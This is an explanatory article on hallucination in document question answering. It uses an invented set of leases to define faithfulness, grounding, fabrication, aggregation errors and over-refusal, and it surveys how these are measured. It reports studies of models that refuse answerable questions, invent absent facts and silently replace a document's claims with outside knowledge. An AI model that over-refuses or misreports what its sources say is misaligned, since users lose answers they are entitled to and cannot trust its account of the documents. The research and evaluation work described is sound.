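# Hallucination in document question answering: faithfulness, grounding, fabrication and aggregation errors

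## What is document question answering, and how can an answer go wrong?

In document question answering, a language model (a program that generates text) receives a question along with a set of documents, such as contracts, reports or articles. Its task, as Roig (2026) describes it in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, is to answer accurately from what is in the documents "and only what is in them". Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, list legal discovery, medical analysis, financial due diligence and literature review among its uses. Consumers can also upload their own sources to Google's NotebookLM and ask about them. According to Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*, the chat replies draw only on those sources.

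The restriction matters because a model already has information from its training, stored in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers call this information parametric knowledge. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, point out that it can be incomplete, wrong or out of date, and that it lacks things like a client's files or yesterday's news. Where parametric knowledge conflicts with the documents, the answer should follow the documents.

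Models do not always keep to that rule. Banerjee and colleagues hid statements in long texts and asked questions that depended on them. GLM-5.2 answered 79% of questions correctly when the hidden statements agreed with common knowledge and 72% when they contradicted it, while GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 28% to 8%. Even a correct answer may not come from the documents. Tang and colleagues note that a model may answer from parametric knowledge and attach a suitable citation afterwards. To find out whether the documents made a difference, evaluators have to remove or alter the relevant passage and see whether the answer changes.

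### How the documents reach the model

Models process text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough estimate of 75 English words per 100 tokens. Context length is the number of tokens a model is given at once, and the context window is the most it can take. The instructions, documents, question and reply must all fit inside this window. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of 1 million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, for current Claude models. Roig (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, used a collection of 110 short business documents for tests at 32,000 tokens and one of 637 documents for tests at 200,000.

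The simplest way to give a model documents is to put them whole into the prompt, which engineers call context stuffing. The model then has every fact the answer needs, but accuracy tends to fall as prompts get longer, as Anthropic warns its customers. Roig compared 26 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points in overall accuracy. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to the newest models.

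Many collections are too big for any model's context window. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, searches the collection for passages and gives only those to the model with the question. In the basic version, software cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then turns the question into a vector too and picks the chunks whose vectors are most similar. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains that the language model takes no part in this search. A user may not notice whether a system is using RAG. On paid plans, for example, Anthropic switches a Claude project to RAG automatically when the uploaded files come near the context limit.

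Retrieval can introduce errors before the model reads any text. Cutting a document into chunks can separate a fact from the text that shows whom it concerns. A chunk that gives a monthly rent is of little use if the tenant's name is in the previous chunk. The search may also return only part of what a question needs. Banerjee and colleagues cut 609 news articles into 6,296 chunks and used questions that each required two to four facts from different articles. With ten chunks per question, the search found at least one required fact for 82% of the questions, but every required fact for only 19%.

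In agentic retrieval, the model runs the search itself. It writes a query, receives results, and then writes either another query or an answer. Tang and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary RAG by who controls the sequence of steps. A system can search several times and still not be agentic if its designer set the steps in advance. An agent chooses as it goes whether to search, what to search for, which source to use and when to stop. This helps with questions where nobody can plan the search beforehand, but an agent can also stop too early, and grading only the final answer does not show whether it did.

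### Four leases and four questions

Four invented leases make the possible errors easier to see. They are like those that Roig generates by computer for a test called RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating). One landlord, Harlow Estates, has three tenants. Ana Ruiz pays $1,200 a month, and her lease sets a pet deposit of $300. Ben Okoye pays $1,500 and Carla Simms pays $900, and neither of their leases has a pet clause. Another landlord, Meridian Lettings, rents to Dev Patel for $2,000 a month.

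Suppose a user gives a model these leases and asks four questions.

*What is Ben Okoye's monthly rent?* One lease states the answer, $1,500, and the model only has to find it and copy it out.

If a user asks, "What is Ben Okoye's pet deposit?" and his lease doesn't include one, the deposit is an absent field, which is a detail missing from a document that exists. The correct answer is that the lease doesn't list a pet deposit.

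*What is Orla Finch's monthly rent?* No lease mentions anyone of that name, so she is an absent entity. The correct answer is that she is not in the documents.

"What is the total monthly rent from Harlow's tenants?" is an aggregation question, which means the model must count, sum, list or compare facts from several documents to answer it. Roig breaks such questions into three steps: identify all the relevant documents, extract the relevant fact from each, and do the computation. Here the model must find the three Harlow leases, exclude Patel's, and add $1,200, $1,500 and $900 to get $3,600.

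The questions about the pet deposit and Finch both call for abstention, which means saying that the documents do not contain the answer. Under the grading instructions for *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models hold back on questions they cannot answer, both "I don't know" and a reply that points out a problem with the question count as abstention. A reply that takes the question at face value and answers it without any sign of doubt does not count.

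### Five ways of failing

Each question has at least one characteristic wrong answer, and the question about Okoye's rent has two.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okoye's rent | $1,500 | $1,200 | Misreading |
| Okoye's pet deposit | None stated | $250 | Inventing an absent field |
| Finch's rent | Not in the documents | $1,100 | Inventing an absent entity |
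| Harlow's total rent | $3,600 | $2,700 | Aggregation error |
| Okoye's rent | $1,500 | "Not stated" | Over-refusal |

In a **misreading**, the documents state Okoye's rent but the reply gives a different figure, here the rent from Ruiz's lease. If the model had all four leases in its prompt, the fault lies in how it used them. With RAG the cause is harder to identify, because the chunk with Okoye's rent may never have reached the model. Tang and colleagues criticize tests that mark only the final answer because such tests don't show whether the model ignored the evidence or the search never found it. One remedy is to require citations. Banerjee and colleagues number the lines of the text and require each answer to cite the lines it rests on, and their strictest score gives credit only when both the answer and the citation are correct. If a reply gives $1,200 and cites a line of Ruiz's lease,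 the reader can at least see which document the model confused with Okoye's.

**Inventing an absent field.** No lease contains the figure $250. Giving a specific answer where the documents contain none is fabrication. Answering $300 would also be fabrication, because that figure appears in Ruiz's lease and nothing in the documents makes it Okoye's deposit. The mistake is easy to make because Okoye is a real tenant, his lease is in the collection, and leases commonly include a pet deposit.

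**Inventing an absent entity.** The rent of $1,100 for Orla Finch is also fabrication, but she does not appear in the documents at all, so there is no lease of hers to misread. Roig considers such questions especially useful for testing because any specific answer must be invented. RIKER draws the names in these questions from the same pool as the names in its documents, so a model cannot tell from the name alone that an entity is absent.

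**Aggregation error.** One kind of aggregation error is to leave out an item, as when an answer gives Harlow's total rent as $2,700 by omitting Simms's lease. The other two rents are correct, and so is the addition. The model might have overlooked Simms's lease in a long prompt, or a search might have returned only the other two leases.

**Over-refusal** occurs when the model abstains although the documents contain the answer. Nothing in the reply is invented, but the user doesn't get a figure that is in the lease, and may conclude that the lease is defective. In safety research, the term instead means a model's refusal of harmless requests, as in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025).

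Models that fabricate less tend to over-refuse more, declining questions they should answer. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that models could answer from a passage and altered the question or the passage. Some changes were small enough that a careful reader could still answer, while others made declining the only right response. They tested more than 30 models. On the single-document questions, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of those it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of those it should have answered. Across models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78. Even the answerable questions contained small, deliberate flaws, so a plain question like the one about Okoye's rent would probably draw fewer refusals. All of the models are from 2025 or earlier.

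Researchers disagree about how many of these five failures should be called hallucinations, but telling them apart is useful in practice whatever they are called. Suppose three systems each get one of the four lease questions wrong. System A gives Okoye's rent as $1,200, system B gives Finch a rent of $1,100, and system C replies "not stated" when asked for Okoye's rent. All three have an error rate of 25%, but they need different fixes. The owner of system A should look at how it finds and reads leases. System B needs to abstain more often and system C less often, so an instruction that helps one would make the other worse. A system that replied "not stated" to all four questions would still get half of them right. Banerjee and colleagues found a similar problem with overall scores when they asked five models about research papers. With RAG, the models abstained on 24% to 40% of the questions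 that the papers did answer, compared with 13% to 18% when they were given the whole papers. The overall scores still looked tied, because the papers held no answer to 24% of the questions, and on those the RAG systems' greater readiness to abstain was correct.

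## What makes an answer faithful to its documents?

An answer is faithful when everything it asserts is stated in the documents or follows from what they state. "Ben Okoye pays $1,500 a month" is faithful to the four leases because his lease gives that figure. "Harlow's three tenants pay $3,600 a month in all" is also faithful because it gives the sum of their rents, even though no lease contains that number. Many researchers use "hallucination" to mean a failure of faithfulness. Others use it for any false statement, or only for false statements made with confidence, so the same wrong answer may count as a hallucination in one paper but not in another.

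### From machine translation to attribution

"Hallucination" had a positive meaning when it entered computing. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to computer vision, where it meant adding plausible detail to sharpen an image or fill in a missing part. Researchers working on image captions later used it for the error of mentioning objects that are not in the picture.

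In work on text, the word "hallucination" took hold in machine translation. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used it for output "completely untethered from the source material", which they found translation systems sometimes produced. They compared the output with the sentence to be translated, regardless of whether it was true of the world.

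Summaries are harder to judge, because one can be right except for a single word. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if it contains any text the document does not support, though they allow paraphrases and sound inferences. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the document and extrinsic if it adds material that is not there. One of their news articles was about Zac Goldsmith, a candidate for mayor of London, and named Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. A system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", which was intrinsic because the name and the office both came from the article but the article did not connect them in that way. Another summary called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which was extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article.

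Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles and had three annotators mark hallucinations in five summaries of each, four by computer systems and one by the BBC's journalists. They counted only words that all three annotators had marked. By that measure, 73% to 79% of the systems' summaries contained a hallucination, and so did 77% of the journalists'. The journalists had written their sentences as introductions and often included true background that the article left out. A hallucination in this sense can therefore be true, but more than 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations (those that add information not found in the article) were false. These systems are far weaker than current models, so the rates are only of historical interest.

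Maynez and colleagues concluded that adding true information to a summary is acceptable. This does not apply to document question answering, where answers may use only what is in the documents.

The survey by Ji and colleagues made the source-based meaning standard. It defines hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" and treats faithfulness as the opposite. It keeps the labels intrinsic and extrinsic but defines them differently from Maynez and colleagues. In the survey, output is intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Suppose a model says that Okoye's pet deposit is $300, a figure that appears only in Ana Ruiz's lease. Maynez and colleagues would call this intrinsic because it misuses something in the documents. Ji and colleagues would call it extrinsic because nothing in Okoye's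 lease contradicts it. Two papers that report a rate of intrinsic hallucination may therefore be counting different answers.

Support can also be defined by a reader's judgment. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement s "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source passage. The reader must first work out what the statement means in context. For example, "He was 25 years old" cannot be checked alone, so the reader interprets it as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The source gives only his date of birth and the month of release, but the statement still passes because the reader can work out his age from them.

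Some inferences are less clear-cut. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a statement that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. To accept the statement, a reader must add the figures, know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions. Similarly, to accept a figure for Harlow's total rent, a reader must add the three rents and assume that Harlow has no other leases. Under the definition, evaluators can choose how confident the reader must be in such inferences.

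Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave factual accuracy out of their test. A statement that repeats an error in its source still passes, and checking the quality of the source is a separate task.

### How the word spread to any factual error

A chatbot often answers without a document, so there is no source for it to misrepresent. In 2022, Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination for systems that write their own answers to questions. Most of the work they reviewed compared such answers with world knowledge. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that as later research shifted from summaries to question answering, it began comparing outputs with facts about the world rather than with a given input.

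Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, use "hallucination" for errors of both factuality and faithfulness. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them, as when a model says that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied or from the model's own output. For example, a summary might put the source of the Nile in the mountains when the supplied text says the Great Lakes region. They also count failures to follow an instruction and breaks in logic as faithfulness hallucinations, so the category can include a slip in arithmetic, such as a solution that correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

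The wider meaning of "hallucination" is now common. *HAD*, a 2025 paper on detecting hallucinations, defines them as output that seems credible but is either factually incorrect or unfaithful to its context. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also covers both. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) cautions that researchers sometimes use "hallucination" and "factuality" interchangeably although the concepts differ. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the number of overlapping classifications as a sign that the field is still settling its terms.

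In document question answering, an answer can be faithful without being factual, or factual without being faithful. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, point out that a supplied text may conflict with a model's parametric knowledge. An answer that follows the text is then factually wrong if the text is wrong, while one that follows the model's parametric knowledge is unfaithful even if it is true. A hallucination rate measured on a chatbot without documents is therefore a poor guide to how faithfully the same model will answer questions about a set of leases.

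### Faithful, factual and correct

An answer is factual if it is true of the world. It is correct if it answers the question and matches the right answer, which in document question answering comes from the documents. Faithfulness, factuality and correctness usually occur together, but each can occur without the others.

Suppose a typing error in Okoye's lease puts his rent at $1,500, but he and the landlord agreed on $1,600, and he pays that amount. If a model answers "$1,500", its answer is faithful to the lease and correct by the rules of the task, but it is not factual because the lease is wrong.

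The reverse case is an answer of "$1,600", which is true but not supported by any lease, so a test based on the leases would mark it wrong. A model's training data is unlikely to include a private tenant's real rent, but it often includes enough about well-known people and places for the model to replace a document's claims with outside facts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, measured how often models do this without telling the user. In their opening example, a student writes that Confucius was a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A model asked to summarize the text may write that he was a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, which misrepresents what the student wrote even though it is historically accurate.

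Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names in them with wrong ones. In one version, GPT-4o chose a plausible substitute of the same type. In the other, software added random noise to the vector that represents the name and chose the word closest to the result. Eight models from OpenAI and Meta then summarized the altered texts, rephrased them and answered questions about them. The researchers counted an output as a silent correction when it contained the original name and not the substitute.

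In its summaries, GPT-4o silently corrected 5.4% of the names replaced by the noise method and 2.1% of those replaced by plausible substitutes. These figures are low mainly because summaries leave out most names. Of the altered names that the summaries mentioned, in either original or altered form, GPT-4o corrected about a third with the noise method and a tenth with the plausible substitutes. The noise method can replace a full name with one odd word, which may make the error easier to notice.

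Larger models generally made more silent corrections than smaller ones from the same company. Li and colleagues asked questions with two options, the name in the altered text and the true name. GPT-4.1 chose the name in the text 64% of the time, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B chose it 83% of the time. The models had answered the same questions correctly from the unaltered text, so trouble finding the answer probably doesn't explain these results. Telling GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to use only the given text roughly halved their rate of silent correction in summaries. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

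A silent correction does the most harm when the user needs to find the error. A lawyer checking Okoye's lease needs to know that it lists the rent as $1,500. The most useful reply would give that figure and add that it may be wrong. This reply is still faithful because the lease does list that rent, whatever Okoye actually pays.

A faithful answer can also be useless. If a user asks for Okoye's rent and the model replies "Ana Ruiz pays $1,200 a month", the statement is true and the leases support it, but it doesn't answer the question. Maynez and colleagues saw the same weakness in automatic checks for support. A system could pass by copying the first sentence of the document, since a document always supports its own sentences. Their remedy was to combine such checks with a comparison against a reference summary.

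Huang and colleagues would classify some replies of this kind as hallucinations. In one of their examples, a user asks a model to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. They call this a faithfulness hallucination because the reply departs from the instruction. In the narrower sense, an answer is faithful if the documents support what it asserts, so replying to the wrong question is a failure of correctness rather than faithfulness.

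Finally, a correct answer may contain something unfaithful. Suppose the reply is "$1,500, due on the first of the month", but the lease gives no due date. The rent is right and the due date is invented, yet a grader who looks only for the rent will give full marks. Longer answers have more room for additions like this.

### Reference worlds and the closed-world rule

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to bring these usages under one definition. In their opening example, a model is given a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues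 argue that the two disagree only about what should count as the truth, and that researchers should specify this for every evaluation.

Their definition has several parts. The reference world, W, is whatever the evaluator takes as the truth, such as a document, a database or the state of a game. It includes rules about what is possible in that world. The view, V, is the part of W that the model gets to see. The conflict policy, P, settles which source wins when sources disagree. Given an input x, a truth function T then assigns each claim c one of three values:

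T(x, c) = true, false or unknown

An output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one of its claims is false. A claim whose truth value is unknown does not count as false.

For the lease questions, W is the set of four leases, and P is the rule that they override the model's parametric knowledge. If all four leases are in the model's prompt, V is the whole of W. The claim that Okoye pays $1,200 is false, and therefore a hallucination, because the figure in his lease is $1,500. It would still be a hallucination if a search had failed to return the relevant part of his lease, because the truth function evaluates claims against W, not V. The definition therefore treats a misreading and a failed search alike when both lead to the same wrong figure, though knowing V helps to find the cause.

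Orla Finch is a harder case because she appears in none of the leases. When a model says that she pays $1,100 a month, the leases neither confirm the claim nor rule it out, since she might rent from somebody else. The claim is therefore unknown, and the definition, taken literally, does not count it as a hallucination, even though it is the plainest invention in the lease example.

The verdict changes if the evaluator adds a closed-world rule, which treats anything the documents do not state as false. The leases mention no rent for Finch, so under this rule she pays none, and the answer that gives her a rent is a hallucination. Okoye's invented pet deposit of $250 also becomes a hallucination. Of the four wrong answers in the example that give a figure, two count as hallucinations without the rule and all four do with it. If an evaluator reports a hallucination rate without saying whether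 the rule was applied, readers cannot tell which count it reflects.

The worked examples in Liu and colleagues' paper differ on whether a claim missing from the source is false or unknown. Their summarization example includes a rule that the article is a complete account of events. In another example, a program has to click a button on a web page, and a reference to any button not in the page's code is false because the code contains every button that exists. But in their example of retrieval-augmented generation, a model invents a population of two million for the fictional country of Freedonia, and they mark the claim as unknown because no retrieved document gives a population. Document question answering resembles the Freedonia case unless someone specifies that the documents are complete.

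Totals depend on the same assumption. The answer $3,600 is right only if Harlow has no tenants other than those in the leases. Without a closed-world rule, the leases show only that Harlow receives at least $3,600. The answer $2,700 would still be false, but it would be unknown whether $4,000 is true, since a fourth tenant could be paying the other $400.

The rule can lead to wrong conclusions because an omission from a document is often weak evidence. If everything unstated is untrue, the leases support the conclusion that Okoye owes no pet deposit, although he and the landlord might have agreed on one in a separate letter. "The lease does not list a pet deposit" is the safer answer. An evaluator can avoid the problem by treating each answer as a claim about the documents, as Rashkin and colleagues do. "According to the leases, Orla Finch pays $1,100" is false whether or not the leases are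 complete. This works well for document question answering, where the user has asked what the documents contain, but the evaluator needs to state this choice.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also leaves open how to break an answer into claims and how to treat hedged ones. They advise against merging "Finch probably pays $1,100" with "Finch pays $1,100", because the two are different claims. They say that their definition covers only errors in a model's picture of the world, and excludes cases in which a model is uncertain but has learned from its training to sound sure. But the formal test cannot separate these, because it examines only the claims in the output. It treats a false rent that the model guessed the same way as one that it got from a misreading.

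### Two narrower definitions

Other researchers want to narrow the meaning of "hallucination". In *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) separate it from factuality. They define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and factuality as agreement with an outside authority. A model that repeats a falsehood common in its training data has therefore made a factual error but has not hallucinated. They argue that the two problems need different remedies. For example, teaching a model to refuse when it is uncertain can reduce hallucination but does not add to its knowledge.

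Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" in a third sense, for output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes. Intrinsic output contradicts the input or lacks support in it. An invented rent for Finch seems to fit both descriptions, so two evaluators could agree that it is a hallucination but label it differently.

One of their tests resembles the Finch question without the leases. They asked 13 models about things that do not exist, such as made-up animals and products. Llama-3.1-405B treated the invention as real on 7% of the questions, the lowest rate, and Mistral-7B did so on 86%, the highest. In a separate test on facts from Wikipedia, they assume that the models trained on it, because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data. This matters less in document question answering, because a private lease is unlikely to be in the training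 data and evaluators can compare the answer with the lease itself.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "hallucination" only for confident errors. They count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. "Orla Finch pays $1,100" is confident, while "I'm not sure, but maybe $1,100" and a refusal to answer are not. They exclude hedged errors because a hedge warns the reader to check, while an error stated flatly gives no such warning and is more dangerous.

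They then sort confident errors by rewording the question and varying the instructions and the settings that control word choice. If any variation produces the right answer without adding information, the error is a "semantic illusion". The term comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If no variation helps, the error is a "confabulation". Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucination and found that the methods for reducing it worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Their work concerns what models learn in training. In the lease example, the corresponding check would be whether rewording the question changes the answer from $1,200 to $1,500. If it does, the model can read the figure in Okoye's lease, and changing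 the prompt may be enough to fix the error.

To see how others use the word, Kim and colleagues also collected 91 papers on text with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The share that holds Kim and colleagues' strict view is probably even lower, since "plausible" is a looser requirement than "confident". Just 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. When the researchers surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, 23 said that hallucination and uncertainty should be distinguished, but only four said that their own work had done so. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that the way papers use the word is a poor guide to what researchers think it should mean.

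Their labeling scheme does not fit document question answering without changes. It gives each question one label, based on the original reply and all the variations. If the model is never right but expresses uncertainty even once, the label is uncertainty, not hallucination. Suppose a model confidently and falsely tells a user that Finch pays $1,100, then says "I don't know" when a different prompt invites it to. The scheme may not count the false answer as a hallucination. The scheme also treats correct answers and expressions of uncertainty as separate outcomes, although abstaining is the correct answer when a question asks about an entity absent from the documents.

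### The lease answers under each definition

The table below applies these definitions to the wrong answers from the lease example. It assumes that the model states each figure without hedging, even when asked again. The last column takes "not stated" literally, as a false claim about Okoye's lease, except where a definition treats refusals separately. A bare "I can't answer that" makes no claim about the lease.

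| Definition | Okoye's rent: $1,200 | Okoye's pet deposit: $250 | Finch's rent: $1,100 | Harlow's total: $2,700 | Okoye's rent: "Not stated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues; Ji and colleagues | Yes, intrinsic | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, intrinsic | Yes, intrinsic |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Not attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable |
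| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, no closed-world rule | Yes | No, unknown | No, unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, closed-world rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, refusal |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, refusal |

The misread rent and the wrong total are failures under every definition, although many evaluators report aggregation errors like the wrong total separately. The closed-world rule determines whether the invented deposit and the invented rent count as failures. An evaluator's decision on the over-refusal depends on whether they read it as a claim or as a refusal.

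Papers also use "grounding" in different senses, which matters when comparing their results. Rashkin and colleagues use "groundedness" for agreement with outside evidence, which is close to support. In Roig's RIKER test, grounding accuracy is the share of questions about facts stated in a single document that the model answers correctly. A model that declined every question would score zero, even though it asserted nothing unsupported. If asked for the rent, a model could get full marks for answering "$1,500, due on the first of the month" even though the lease doesn't support the due date.

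## How is faithfulness measured on free-form answers?

When the right answer is a single figure, a program can compare the reply with it directly. A reply in full sentences is harder to mark because it may contain several claims, only some of them supported, and because two equally good replies may share few words. Evaluators therefore usually split the reply into claims and check each one against the documents.

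### From claims to a score

Suppose a user asks for the main terms of Ben Okoye's lease, and a model replies, "Ben Okoye rents from Harlow Estates. He pays $1,500 a month, and his pet deposit is $250." The evaluator first splits the reply into claims that can stand alone, replacing "he" and "his" with the tenant's name:

1. Ben Okoye rents from Harlow Estates.
2. Ben Okoye pays $1,500 a month.
3. Ben Okoye's pet deposit is $250.

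Next, the evaluator compares each claim with the documents. Okoye's lease supports the first two. It has no pet clause, so the third is unsupported. The last step is to divide:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims = 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67

RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, uses this formula and has a language model do both the splitting and the checking. DeepEval is a similar toolkit. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) describes both as tools for measuring whether an answer makes only claims that the supplied text supports.

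The score depends partly on how the reply is split into claims. If the splitter also lists "Ben Okoye is a tenant" as a claim, the score rises to 0.75, although the reply is the same. A model that surrounds an invented figure with safe, obvious statements also scores higher than one that gives the figure alone. The formula weights all claims equally, so a wrong zip code lowers the score as much as a wrong rent.

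Averaging over many replies also hides how unsupported claims are distributed among them. If ten replies each contain nine supported claims and one unsupported claim, the mean faithfulness is 0.90, but the hallucination rate, measured as the share of replies with any unsupported claim, is 100%. If nine of the replies are fully supported and the tenth is entirely invented, the mean is still 0.90, but the hallucination rate is 10%.

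Some evaluators set a threshold between these extremes. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) break a reply into fragments and count the whole reply as hallucinated when the share of bad fragments exceeds a threshold α chosen by the user. A third of the claims about Okoye's lease are bad, so if each claim is one fragment, the reply fails when α is 0 and passes when α is 0.4.

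Another approach, called span-level labeling, is to mark the exact words that lack support. Maynez and colleagues' annotators did this for summaries, and RAGTruth, a collection that Niu and colleagues published in 2024, did the same for the output of RAG systems. In the reply about Okoye's lease, an annotator would mark "his pet deposit is $250" and leave the rest unmarked. Span labels show developers where an error is, and they don't depend on how someone splits the reply into claims. Researchers mostly use RAGTruth to train and test automatic detectors. In the parts that Hu and colleagues used, human annotators had found hallucinations in 510 of 989 replies from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and in 399 of 989 from one with 13 billion, though both models are several generations old.

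### Supported, or only not contradicted

A document can support a claim, contradict it or not mention it. Okoye's lease doesn't mention a pet deposit, so a checker will reject the $250 if it checks whether the lease supports each claim, but accept it if it only checks whether the lease contradicts each claim. The reply scores 2 out of 3 on the first check and 3 out of 3 on the second.

Checking whether the documents support a claim and checking whether they contradict it will both catch a misreading. If the reply misstates Okoye's rent as $1,200, his lease fails to support the claim and also contradicts it. The two checks can give different results for a fabrication, because the documents often contain nothing that contradicts it. A test for contradictions will therefore miss many of the errors that people most associate with hallucination.

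DeepEval's faithfulness score can be high even when a system has no documents to draw on. Bal and Puhan had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions using passages from a collection of about 40,000, mostly to compare five ways of searching it. The five methods received faithfulness scores from 0.893 to 0.902, while a control run with no passages scored 0.978. If faithfulness means support, the control answers should have scored zero. Bal and Puhan explain that DeepEval compares claims with the retrieved passages, and in the control run there were none to contradict.

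Their other measures did change when the model lacked the documents. Answer relevancy, which measures how directly a reply addresses the question, was between 0.658 and 0.701 with the documents and 0.287 without them. Some of the control replies may have been refusals, since the researchers' standard prompt instructed the model to report insufficient evidence when the documents lacked an answer. A refusal contradicts nothing either, so it would also raise the faithfulness score.

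Anyone who uses such a metric can easily repeat this control by removing the documents and computing the score again. If the score stays high, the metric is not measuring whether the documents support the answer.

Requiring support can also cause a checker to reject a correct answer about missing information. No sentence in the lease states that "Okoye's lease does not list a pet deposit", so a checker that looks for a supporting passage may reject the claim. To accept it, the checker must read the whole lease and find no pet clause, which is impossible if it receives only the retrieved chunks.

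A faithfulness score that checks answers only against retrieved chunks can also miss aggregation errors. If a search misses Carla Simms's lease and the model gives Harlow's total rent as $2,700, a checker that sees only the retrieved leases may give the answer full marks, while a checker with all four leases would mark it wrong. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, score the search and the faithfulness of the answer separately. They tested hundreds of RAG designs and found that changes that improve one score can make the other worse.

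The ratio also ignores relevance, so "Ana Ruiz pays $1,200 a month" scores 1.0 as a reply to a question about Okoye. "I can't answer that" contains no claims about the leases, so the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, and the evaluator has to decide whether to count the reply as perfect, count it as a failure or leave it out. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* that scoring each reply on its own cannot show whether a model would abstain if the evidence were removed.

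### Human annotators, entailment models and language-model judges

Researchers test automatic checkers against human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect. Annotators also disagree about borderline cases, so some datasets include labels such as "questionable" and "benign" between faithful and hallucinated.

A trained entailment model is a cheaper option. It is usually a small language model that estimates whether one text follows from another. Hu and colleagues built their detector on AlignScore, a model of this type. Vectara, which sells RAG software, has trained a detector called HHEM that scores each text from 0 to 1, and treats any text scoring below 0.5 as a hallucination. Such models are fast enough to check thousands of replies, but they may miss many hallucinations. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, an automatically collected table of results,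 lists Vectara's detector with a precision of 100% and a recall of 26.9%. If those figures are right, every answer it flagged contained a hallucination, but it missed almost three-quarters of the hallucinated answers. The table is weak evidence, and Vectara's commercial detector may perform differently from the version listed.

Many evaluators now use a large language model to judge faithfulness. In *LatentAudit*, Yu, Xing and Han (2026) gave GPT-4o a question, the evidence and an answer, and asked whether the evidence fully supported the answer. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a checker rates a random unfaithful answer as more suspect than a random faithful one. Random guessing would score 0.5. On biomedical answers from Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o scored 0.948 and took about 5 seconds per answer. SelfCheckGPT, which asks the original model the same question ten more times and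 looks for inconsistencies, scored 0.871 and took 28 seconds. Their own method, which compares the model's internal activations with a vector that represents the evidence, scored 0.942 and took less than a millisecond, but the evaluator needs access to the model's internals.

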